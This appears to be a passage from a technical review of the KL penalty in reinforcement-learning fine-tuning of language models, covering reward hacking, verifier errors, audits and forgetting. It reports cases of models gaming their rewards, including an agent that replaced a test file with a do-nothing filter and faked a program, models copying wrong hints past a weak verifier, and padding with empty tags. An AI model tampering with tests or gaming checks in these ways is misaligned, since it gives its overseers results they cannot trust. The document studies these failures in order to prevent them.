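Writing $e(y)$ for the error and $\sigma_e$ for its standard deviation under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\le\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

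In the example, $\sigma_e$ is 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can gain at most 0.87 from error. The policy in the last row has a chi-squared divergence of about $10^{19}$. The bound holds only if the errors have finite variance, and it doesn't identify which responses are wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) argue for a chi-squared penalty in *Correlated Proxies*.

### Collapse at a low KL

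Some hacks require only a small change to a response. In majority-vote training, a response earns reward by matching the most common answer in its group, so the developer needs no answer key. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained three models this way on 7,500 MATH problems, with β at 0.005. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, as the policies began giving the same final answer to different problems. In longer runs, accuracy fell almost to zero while the KL stayed low.

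How the penalty adds up over tokens helps explain this. GRPO's k3 estimate is never negative, so small changes throughout a long chain of reasoning accumulate, while a change to the final answer adds to the penalty at only a few tokens. If the policy raises one answer's probability from 20% to certainty, the KL for that change is 1.61 nats. If the developer sums the penalty over tokens with β = 0.005, this offsets about 0.008 of reward, while shifting 1,000 reasoning tokens by 0.02 nats each would offset 0.1. Since the reward depends only on agreement between answers, the policy can increase it without changing its reasoning.

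Ye and colleagues state this argument as a lemma about majority-vote rewards. Consistent with the lemma, they measured a sharp rise in KL on the answer tokens during training and much slower growth on the reasoning tokens. However, the lemma compares KL penalties only informally. It doesn't prove that changing the answer always incurs the smallest penalty, because changing a single early word can switch the method of solution with an equally small penalty.

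Their remedy masks the answer tokens from the reward's gradient, so the policy can increase agreement only by changing the text before them. Training stayed stable when a quarter of that gradient was restored, degraded gradually with half, and collapsed quickly with three-quarters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method, which also scores agreement differently, averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 42.2% without the mask. Ordinary majority voting reached 41.4% at its best checkpoint, and training with the correct answers reached 43.9%.

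Performance can also deteriorate when the answer key is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint and used it as the reference. Without a penalty, the training reward kept rising while AIME accuracy fell. Penalties with β of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, the policy stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

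Huang and colleagues distinguish this failure from classical reward hacking, because the reward measured correctness in both training and testing. The policy had overfitted to ways of solving the training problems that didn't work as well on new ones. They attribute the penalty's failure to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, which allows a policy to drop many of the reference's solutions with little increase in the penalty. After 100 further training steps, larger coefficients had sharply reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less.

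That measurement supports the claim that the policy lost solutions, but the direction of the penalty can't fully explain why. The main runs used k3 in the loss, where its gradient is that of a token-level forward KL. Runs with k2, whose gradient is that of a token-level reverse KL, showed the same pattern. Both penalties act only on text the policy wrote, so neither can directly restore a solution that the policy no longer starts to write.

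The remedy in *ARMOR* fits this second explanation. Huang and colleagues included one correct response sampled from the reference in each group. This gave the policy examples of solutions it might otherwise have stopped producing, and it stabilised accuracy, which the penalty had failed to do.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) that developers can't, in general, set β by watching the training data for signs of hacking when the verifier is the only source of feedback on correctness.

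They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let $P$ be the probability that it accepts a response, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is $P(1-q)$, which can fall while $P$ rises. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups: correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The log-odds of a hack among accepted responses change at a rate equal to the dot product of $s_H-s_G$ with the gradient of $P$. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, that gradient is

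$$\nabla P=P(1-P)\big[(s_G-s_N)+q\,(s_H-s_G)\big]$$

Substituting it gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=P(1-P)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative and, for fixed gradients, grows with $q$, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. Moya and colleagues illustrated this in a simple one-step decision problem. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

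A KL penalty can't guarantee fewer reward hacks without also losing correct responses. Suppose the verifier accepts two responses, one correct and one a hack. Swapping their true labels doesn't change the rewards, samples or gradients, so no monitor that relies on these can distinguish a run with hacks from one without, and no correction that relies on them can provide that guarantee. The KL penalty uses the policy's and the reference's probabilities, which don't change with the labels either.

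This result covers guarantees that hold under every possible labelling, and a developer may know more than the proof assumes. If people have read samples from the reference and found few hacks, a penalty that keeps the policy close to it has some value, but the evidence for that value comes from checking responses.

Moya and colleagues also tested the effect of additional checks. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a set of rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

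They then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Their method lowers the probability of hacks found by the audits, after removing the part of the update that would immediately change the acceptance rate. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This hack followed a simple pattern, so partial audits might be less effective when hacks take many unrelated forms.

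### Where the penalty has helped

The best evidence for the penalty comes from work with learned reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people preferred summaries from moderately optimised policies. When a weaker penalty let policies move further from the original model, people rated the summaries lower, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Human ratings of InstructGPT were also poor with no penalty (β = 0) and best at a small positive β.

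In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with noise added to the preference labels. They trained several proxy reward models instead of one and rewarded the policy with a cautious combination of their scores. This reduced overoptimisation under PPO, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

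The penalty and the ensemble complement each other. The ensemble lowers the reward for responses its members disagree on, which gives training some information about which changes to avoid. The penalty limits how far the policy moves towards responses that all the members misjudge in the same way. Neither helps much if the reference model already produces such responses often.

### Changing the reward or the gradient

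Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious reward from the same objective as the penalty. If $r$ varies across the members of an ensemble, their effective reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the members' scores. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. The mean is 0.8. The exact formula gives 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, so a policy that is freer to leave the reference faces a more cautious reward. The approximation is exact for normally distributed scores, but here it fails at β = 0.1, where it gives about −0.09, below the score of every member. The derivation is theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues don't test it in training.

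With verifiable rewards, developers can repair the verifier. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors from their multiplication task. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every problem, while the other removed wrong answers specific to each problem. Accuracy after training was 8 percentage points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate, a difference that counting the verifier's errors would not have revealed.

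Gradient regularisation leaves the reward unchanged and needs no reference model. It penalises the size of the objective's gradient. Writing $J$ for the expected reward and $\gamma$ for a coefficient, a typical form maximises

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Gradient regularization favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) present it as a remedy for hacking with both learned and verifiable rewards in *Gradient regularization mitigates reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback and verifiable rewards*.

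Moya and colleagues got a less favourable result in a decision problem with a small neural policy. Gradient regularisation made hacks more likely, as did ordinary training, while their audit-based correction made hacks rarer and correct responses more common. This failure is possible in principle with a pass/fail reward because once every response passes the verifier, the expected reward is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. A policy that always hacks then incurs no gradient penalty. Gradient regularisation can still help if it steers training away from the hack before that point, but whether it does depends on the task.

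## When can the explicit term be dropped?

Setting β to zero is least risky when the reward comes from a reliable check, the run is short or closely monitored, the responses come from a nearly current policy, and someone tests the other abilities the model must keep. The clearest reason to keep the penalty is that the reward comes from a learned model. Between these cases the evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from single comparisons on small models.

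### The case for setting β to zero

Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary. This argument is convincing when the checker compares a number with a known answer, but less so when the model is an agent that can run commands, because it may be able to tamper with the checker.

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model without a penalty to complete command-line tasks. The paper's first version, from June 2026, reports a light check of the model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks. The check found cheating on three tasks, of a kind the starting model had not shown. On one task, the model replaced a test file with a filter that did nothing in two attempts. On another, also in two attempts, it built a fake copy of the program it was supposed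 to use to train a network. All these attempts scored zero, so they didn't inflate the result. The check covered no model trained with a penalty, so it can't show whether a penalty would have helped.

A reward of 0 or 1 can also come from another model. *GLM-5* (the 2026 report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University) describes binary rewards from "judge models or evaluation systems", depending on the subject. A judge model can make the same kinds of mistake as a reward model, but capping the reward at 1 rules out the extreme rewards that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

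Another argument for dropping the penalty is that a good reasoning policy lies far from the starting model. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *APO* that a penalty makes it very hard for the policy to master problems that are very hard for the reference model. With a pass/fail reward, though, the KL divergence required is modest. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it needs a divergence of only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The penalty then subtracts 0.014 from the reward at β = 0.001, but 0.55 at β = 0.04, which is a serious obstacle.

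The argument for dropping the term is stronger for long responses, because a little drift at each token adds up to a noticeable penalty even at β = 0.001. Some of that drift may be useless, such as a new verbal habit. But if the policy gets more answers right because it checks its work or tries a second method, the penalty discourages that improvement too.

Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, so a frozen copy at two bytes per weight would take about 1.5 terabytes. The time saved is often smaller. Ivison and colleagues typically used two groups of processors for training and six for generating responses, and the reference model would have added one scoring pass to a process that spends most of its time on generation.

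### Recipes that dropped it

Developers mostly cite speed, final scores and computation as reasons for dropping the term. DAPO and Dr. GRPO set β to zero in 2025. *Magistral*, also from 2025, says that the policy moved far from the reference model even with a penalty, so keeping that model wasn't worth the computation. Hong and colleagues say that DAPO and MM-Eureka, a project on models that read images as well as text, removed the penalty to improve performance.

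*GLM-5* (2026) removes the KL term from the original IcePop objective for a similar reason, "to accelerate RL improvement". IcePop, which GLM-5 uses with GRPO in its reasoning stage, discards tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. This stage trains on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, with 32 responses per prompt and no reuse of old samples.

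GLM-5's developers then had to restore lost skills in another way. The model went through separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general conversation. Because training for one objective after another can degrade earlier abilities, the developers ended with a stage of distillation, in which the policy learns from the final checkpoints of earlier stages. Each token's advantage in this stage is

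$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

treated as a constant. This is the k1 penalty with its sign reversed and an earlier checkpoint in place of the reference. If the teacher were the reference in the three-token example, token A, which the policy overuses, would have an advantage of −0.47, and token C, which it underuses, would have +1.39. There is no other reward, so on average the update reduces the reverse KL from the teacher at each token.

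GLM-5's developers left out the KL term while the policy was learning to reason and added a KL objective at the end. A penalty during the reasoning stage would have pulled the policy towards a model that had not yet learned to reason as well, whereas the distillation teachers already had the skills the developers wanted to keep. This order also moves some of the computation to the end of the run, where the teachers have to score every response. Training on a sequence of different objectives could degrade earlier skills with or without a KL term, so the degradation doesn't show that dropping the penalty was a mistake.

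According to Lambert, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used neither a KL penalty nor a reference model in its training recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

Ivison and colleagues are more informative because they tried a small penalty before deciding against it. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. The penalty made the collapse less severe, but total reward was lower than without it. They report no coefficient or scores, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. They chose β = 0 and relied on other measures for stability, including 32 responses per prompt, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and a different rule for limiting updates.

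Their model improved on tasks outside its training set as well:

| Benchmark | Qwen 3.5 9B | After training with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Lite | 41.9 | 57.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16.1 | 28.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 44.0 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 73.3 | 91.1 |

The last two rows show that a policy can move away from its reference without losing related skills. They are weaker evidence about conversation or factual knowledge, which have little in common with command-line work. Ivison and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 100 updates and normally kept the one with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite. This lets a developer discard the part of a run after the policy collapses, so the recipe includes a form of early stopping even though it has no penalty.

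### Runs that suffered without it

Hong and colleagues compared GRPO with and without the penalty on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They trained it on 20,000 questions, with eight responses to each, and tracked its score on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures. The score rose faster at first without the penalty but later declined, whereas it kept rising with the penalty. The penalised model also did consistently better on general benchmarks of image understanding, and its scores varied less during training.

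The main comparison nevertheless favours dropping the penalty on reasoning tasks:

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with an adaptive penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The 66.1 for the adaptive penalty is its peak during training. If the other scores are peaks too, the table does not show the later decline of the unpenalised run, and a developer who trained for a fixed number of updates might see a smaller gap. The usual penalty also did not preserve every existing skill. On MathVista's statistics questions, the starting model scored 73.8, the penalised model 69.4 and the unpenalised model 78.1.

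Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, as the policy moves away from what the reference knew. Small errors in the reward offer another possible explanation, because their effect grows with the length of the run. An idealised calculation shows how. Suppose each update finds the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

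where $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update and $c$ sets how small the update has to be. Starting from the reference, the policy after $k$ updates is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s_k r}$, and substituting this form gives

$$s_{k+1}=\frac{c\,s_k+1}{c+\beta},\qquad s_k=\frac1\beta\Big[1-\Big(\frac{c}{c+\beta}\Big)^k\Big]$$

With β at zero, $s_k$ is $k/c$ and grows without limit. With a penalty it levels off at $1/\beta$, the value for the optimal policy. Now take two responses that are equally good, and suppose the reward wrongly scores one of them 0.1 higher. With $c=10$ and β = 0.1, the odds between them change by these factors:

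| Updates | No penalty | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 148 | 2.7 |

The two runs would show no difference after 10 updates and a very large one after 500. They separate after roughly $c/\beta$ updates, so a smaller coefficient takes longer to matter. The calculation leaves out sampling noise and the limits of the network, and it doesn't account for the slower start that Hong and colleagues saw with the penalty. Still, it suggests caution about short comparisons in which β appears unimportant.

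In a second experiment, reported in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about the layout of rooms from video, such as how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without a penalty (β = 0), but a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

The coefficient is so small that any effect is surprising. If a 100-token response drifts by 0.02 nats per token, the penalty is equivalent to only 0.0002 of advantage. The penalty may matter mostly when every response in a group fails, because it then supplies GRPO's only gradient on that prompt, however small β is. If the optimiser was Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, even a tiny gradient could move the weights substantially once it was the only one left.

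The result could also be due to chance, since the evidence is a single plot with one curve for each coefficient. The plot shows the format reward, which Liao and colleagues gave when a response laid out its reasoning in the required way. They trained their best models on a plain prompt with no format reward, so the plot doesn't show whether those models needed the penalty. They also suggest that the collapse may reflect the nature of visual-spatial problems.

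The small penalty didn't stop reward hacking. In some responses the model left out the observations the prompt required but still produced a valid format. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, the model padded some responses with empty tags.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another collapse at β = 0, but in a GRPO baseline whose KL term penalised divergence from the sampling policy. The controlled experiments trained models from scratch and had no reference policy. When the researchers removed the KL term, which had a coefficient of 0.04, and gave a reward only at the end of each sequence, error increased during training. This result supports limiting how far a policy moves from the one that generated its samples when it trains on them several times. It does not show whether the policy should stay near its starting point.

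### Partial penalties

A developer doesn't have to choose between a full penalty and none. Hong and colleagues' adaptive penalty, in the last row of their comparison above, relaxes the constraint only for correct responses to hard questions. If a fraction $d$ of the group is wrong, each correct response has the coefficient

$$\beta\,\big(1-e^{\,e\,(d-1)}\big)$$

and each wrong response keeps the full β. In a group of eight, the multiplier on β is 0.91 for each correct response when seven are correct, 0.74 when four are correct and 0.29 when only one is. A rare success can therefore move the policy further from the reference than a routine one. The method shares this aim with the objective that Matrenok and colleagues studied, which also loosens the penalty on prompts that the policy seldom solves.

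The adaptive rule reduces a group's total penalty by only 8% to 14%, depending on how many of the eight responses are correct, if all eight have diverged by the same amount. Yet the MathVista score rose from 60.5 to 66.1. Either it matters a lot which responses the penalty applies to, or some of the gain is due to variation between runs. Two other formulas that lower β as difficulty rises peaked at only 63.5 and 64.6. The three formulas are similar, so the 2.6-point spread between them makes it hard to attribute the gain to the exact shape of any one.

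The full method, which also penalises wrong answers for being too long, improved general skills along with reasoning. Scores rose from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU, two broad tests of image understanding. This is some evidence that a developer can keep part of the penalty's benefit with less harm to reasoning than the full penalty causes.

Developers can also change β during training, but they disagree about whether to lower or raise it. Kakkar and colleagues lowered it to zero during the run. Hong and colleagues report that OThink-MR1, another project on image and text models, raises the penalty as training continues. They also report that MM-Eureka trains without a penalty in its first stage and adds one in its second, when it turns to data from particular subjects. Lowering β makes sense if the main danger is an early loss of entropy, while raising it makes sense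 if the danger is the late decline that Hong and colleagues observed. The papers used different tasks and models, so they don't show which danger is more common.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can also keep β fixed and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* did this in its outer loop, and so did Zhang and colleagues. The penalty then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than a much older one.

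Suppose training reaches the optimal policy before each reset. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor, and after $m$ rounds

$$\pi_m(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, the optimum after $m$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ is the same as for a single run with coefficient $\beta/m$. In the pass/fail example, where the original reference succeeds 20% of the time, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ give success rates of 40%, 65%, 83% and 93%. With a fixed reference, the policy would stop at 40%.

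The policy's total distance from the original reference also keeps growing, but the training log no longer shows it. At the end of the fourth round, the policy is only 0.04 nats from its current reference but 1.27 nats from the original. A developer who resets the reference should keep the original model and occasionally score samples with it to track this distance.

Resets preserve mistakes as well as improvements. If the policy is already exploiting the checker at a reset, the exploit becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. It is safer to test the policy on held-out problems and read some of its responses before resetting. If resets are very frequent, the penalty works almost like a trust region and does little to preserve the starting model's abilities.

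### Conditions to check before setting β to zero

| Condition | What favours dropping the penalty | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Nothing in the human ratings, which favour a small penalty | Well supported |
| Verifiable reward | A checker that the policy can't alter or fool | Mixed |
| Run length | A short run, or regular tests with saved checkpoints | Mixed |
| Old or mismatched samples | Few updates per batch and fresh responses | Mixed |
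| Strength of the starting model | A weak start with little to preserve | Largely untested |
| Other abilities | A narrow use, or a later stage that restores lost skills | Mixed |

The evidence for using a penalty with a learned reward model comes from the human ratings of summaries and of InstructGPT's responses. These results date from 2020 to 2022, and the penalty may be less necessary with better reward models. But no comparable human evaluation in the work discussed here supports dropping it when a reward model supplies the whole reward.

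Many recipes for verifiable rewards work without a penalty, so it isn't always necessary, but their success doesn't show that the checker is safe. Reading accepted responses is more informative than watching the reward, because a hack that passes the checker gets the same reward as a correct answer. If hacks make up 1% of accepted responses, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The developer should read samples from the starting model first. If those already contain hacks, a penalty may preserve them, and it is better to repair the checker.

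Run length matters because a penalty's effect may appear late. In Hong and colleagues' work, the unpenalised run led at first, and the penalty's benefit appeared only later. But Lambert gives an example of an OLMo 2 run that stayed healthy for about a million samples without a penalty, and Huang and colleagues found that moderate penalties only delayed a decline. A long run is therefore a reason to test the model regularly, but length alone doesn't show that a penalty is needed. Developers should compare settings over the full planned run, using final scores as well as best ones.

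The developer can easily check the age of the samples by counting the updates made on each batch, recording how many versions old the sampling policy is, and comparing the probabilities that the generating and training software assign to the same tokens. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, which used responses many updates old, training was unstable without a penalty. Ivison and colleagues allowed responses up to four updates old and also found that a penalty reduced collapse. But they got more reward by stabilising the run in other ways, so the two studies differ on whether the penalty's stability is worth having. The number of turns in a task may matter too. Ivison and colleagues' instabilities grew once the agent took more than 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

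There are plausible arguments for both keeping and dropping the penalty, whether the starting model is strong or weak. A strong model has more abilities that training could damage, but if it already solves many of the problems, a good policy lies close to it and the penalty interferes little. A model that has only learned to predict text may be a poor guide to how a reasoning model should write, but a weak model may need a penalty to keep its responses readable. A useful test would train a weak and a strong version of the same model on the same problems, with and without a penalty. Kakkar and colleagues come closest to this with their two Gemma 4 models, but these also differed in size and in how varied their responses were at the start.

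A developer who needs to preserve a model's other abilities should test them directly instead of relying on β. Hong and colleagues found that the penalty helped on general benchmarks. But InstructGPT lost skills despite its penalty and needed a pretraining term, while Ivison and colleagues' model improved at mathematics and software repair without one. Whether the penalty protects an ability probably depends on how often the training prompts call on it. A penalty on responses to mathematics problems constrains the model's mathematical writing much more directly than its translation or its refusal of harmful requests.

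### Signs that the term should return

The most useful warning sign is that scores on held-out problems fall while the training reward keeps rising. If the KL from the original model is also climbing, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and try a small penalty. Huang and colleagues' results suggest using that checkpoint as the reference instead of the original base model. A penalty strong enough to stop the decline may also stop further improvement.

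A loss of skills outside the training tasks is a better reason to restore the term, especially when no later stage will repair them. So is a rise in malformed or repetitive responses, as in Liao and colleagues' collapsed run. In that case a coefficient of 0.0001 or 0.001 is worth trying first, since it lowers reward only slightly if the penalty proves unnecessary.

Some failures look similar but need a different remedy. If reward drops suddenly just as the generating and training software start assigning different probabilities to the same tokens, the problem is probably the samples, and a reference penalty may only soften the collapse. Lambert describes this mismatch as the main source of failure in long agent tasks. If new reward hacks appear, a penalty is worth trying only if the starting model very rarely used them.

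If it is unclear whether a particular recipe needs the KL term, the developer can compare two runs from the same checkpoint, one with β = 0 and one with β = 0.001. Both runs should use the same prompts and number of updates, and the developer should repeat them with other random seeds if the difference is small. Comparing the resulting models on held-out problems, unrelated abilities and a sample of accepted responses will show whether a faster rise in reward at β = 0 came with a loss elsewhere.

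## What limits drift when there is no penalty?

Without a penalty, drift from the starting model depends on which responses the policy trains on, how large each update is and how many updates it makes. Training on the policy's own responses tends to keep it near the starting model, at least in short runs. Clipping and its newer alternatives limit single updates, but they compare the policy with a recent copy of itself, so in a long run they can't replace a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

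### Learning from the model's own responses

Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the policy already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate fixed answers, including some it would almost never have given. In the earlier pass/fail example, dropping every wrong answer moves the policy 1.61 nats from the reference. Imitating one correct answer that the reference gives once in a million attempts would move it 13.8 nats.

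In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference affects forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts, with answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and compared how well models with the same score on the new task kept their old skills. Reinforcement learning left scores on the old tasks almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them, most steeply in mathematics.

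Finding out what predicts forgetting required hundreds of runs, so the experiments switched to a small image network. The network learned to label handwritten digits, with any even label counting as correct for an even digit, and forgetting was measured by its accuracy on pictures of clothing. Forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL reached 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the R² for forward KL was lower, at 0.71.

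Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in two ways: the policy writes its own training responses, and it also learns from the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry questions:

| Source of responses | Learns from correct responses only | Learns from wrong responses too |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
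| A fixed outside set | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, which contrasts correct and wrong answers |

Both methods in the first row preserved more of the old skills and produced less KL divergence. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether training included wrong ones, although this comparison covers only one task. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

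Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass/fail reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof treats each update as a nearly complete fit to the filtered responses, and it needs conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different policy. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each answer, with two correct answers at 0.15 and 0.05 and the rest of the probability spread over many wrong ones. The expected gradient raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to its probability. When the policy reaches a 90% success rate, the first correct answer is about 96 times as likely as the second, up from 3 times. The policy has lost most of its variety but stayed fairly close to the reference, with a KL of 1.36 nats compared with a minimum of 1.15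 for that success rate.

### Does this protection last?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They then measured the average loss on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. The table gives percentage points for the larger models, and a negative loss means an improvement:

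| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
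| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it barely changed the balance between gains and forgetting, except in the instruction-tuned Llama models. Those models include the only case in the table where GRPO caused noticeable forgetting, so the penalty may matter mainly when there is forgetting to prevent. Clipping can't explain the low forgetting either, because the runs made only one update on each fresh batch, so clipping had no effect.

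The samples don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on responses the model generated at the start of each epoch, and this greatly reduced forgetting, while training only on correct responses from the original model did not.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether KL predicts forgetting. Across their smaller models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and forward KL on the new task. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own original answers to MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks. A low KL on the training prompts is therefore poor evidence that other skills have survived, especially when comparing runs on different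 tasks.

Neither paper shows what happens in a long run. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass through their prompts. Chen and colleagues made two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, or roughly 190 to 310 updates if their batch sizes count prompts. The unpenalised runs by Ivison and colleagues often collapsed after about 300 updates. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was further from the starting policy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test training on responses from older policies, which is common in large systems.

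Relying on this effect is risky. InstructGPT was trained on its own recent samples and with a penalty, yet its reading-comprehension score still fell by 18 points. For a short run with a verifiable reward, on-policy data may make the penalty unnecessary. But it doesn't limit how far the model can drift in a longer run, and it doesn't protect against a reward that favours the wrong responses.

### What clipping lets through

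As the first section showed, PPO's clipping limits movement from the latest sampling policy but not total drift from the reference. For example, a token that becomes 1% more likely with each batch is 4.9 times as likely after 160 batches. If the steps are small, clipping may never act. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the probability ratios between the current and sampling policies approach 1 as the step size shrinks, so clipping drops out of the leading-order training equations.

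Clipping doesn't bound a single update tightly either. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a limit on the KL of one step by assuming that every token's probability ratio stays inside the clipping interval. At $\epsilon=0.2$ the limit is 0.223 nats per token, or 223 nats for a 1,000-token response. Smaller steps give a tighter limit, but PPO doesn't force ratios to stay inside the interval. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has left the interval, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. Updates to other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio further out.

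Clipping also restricts rare tokens far more than common ones, as the section on entropy bonuses explained. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples that show how little this has to do with the amount of probability moved:

| Change in probability | Ratio | Log-ratio | Probability moved | KL for this token against all others |
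|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | +4.61 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.181 |

With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the probability ratio, PPO stops the first change long before it is complete but allows all of the second, even though the second moves 19 times as much probability.

The mismatch comes from what the ratio estimates. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. It also equals an average over the sampling policy $\mu$:

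$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,|r(y)-1|\,\big]$$

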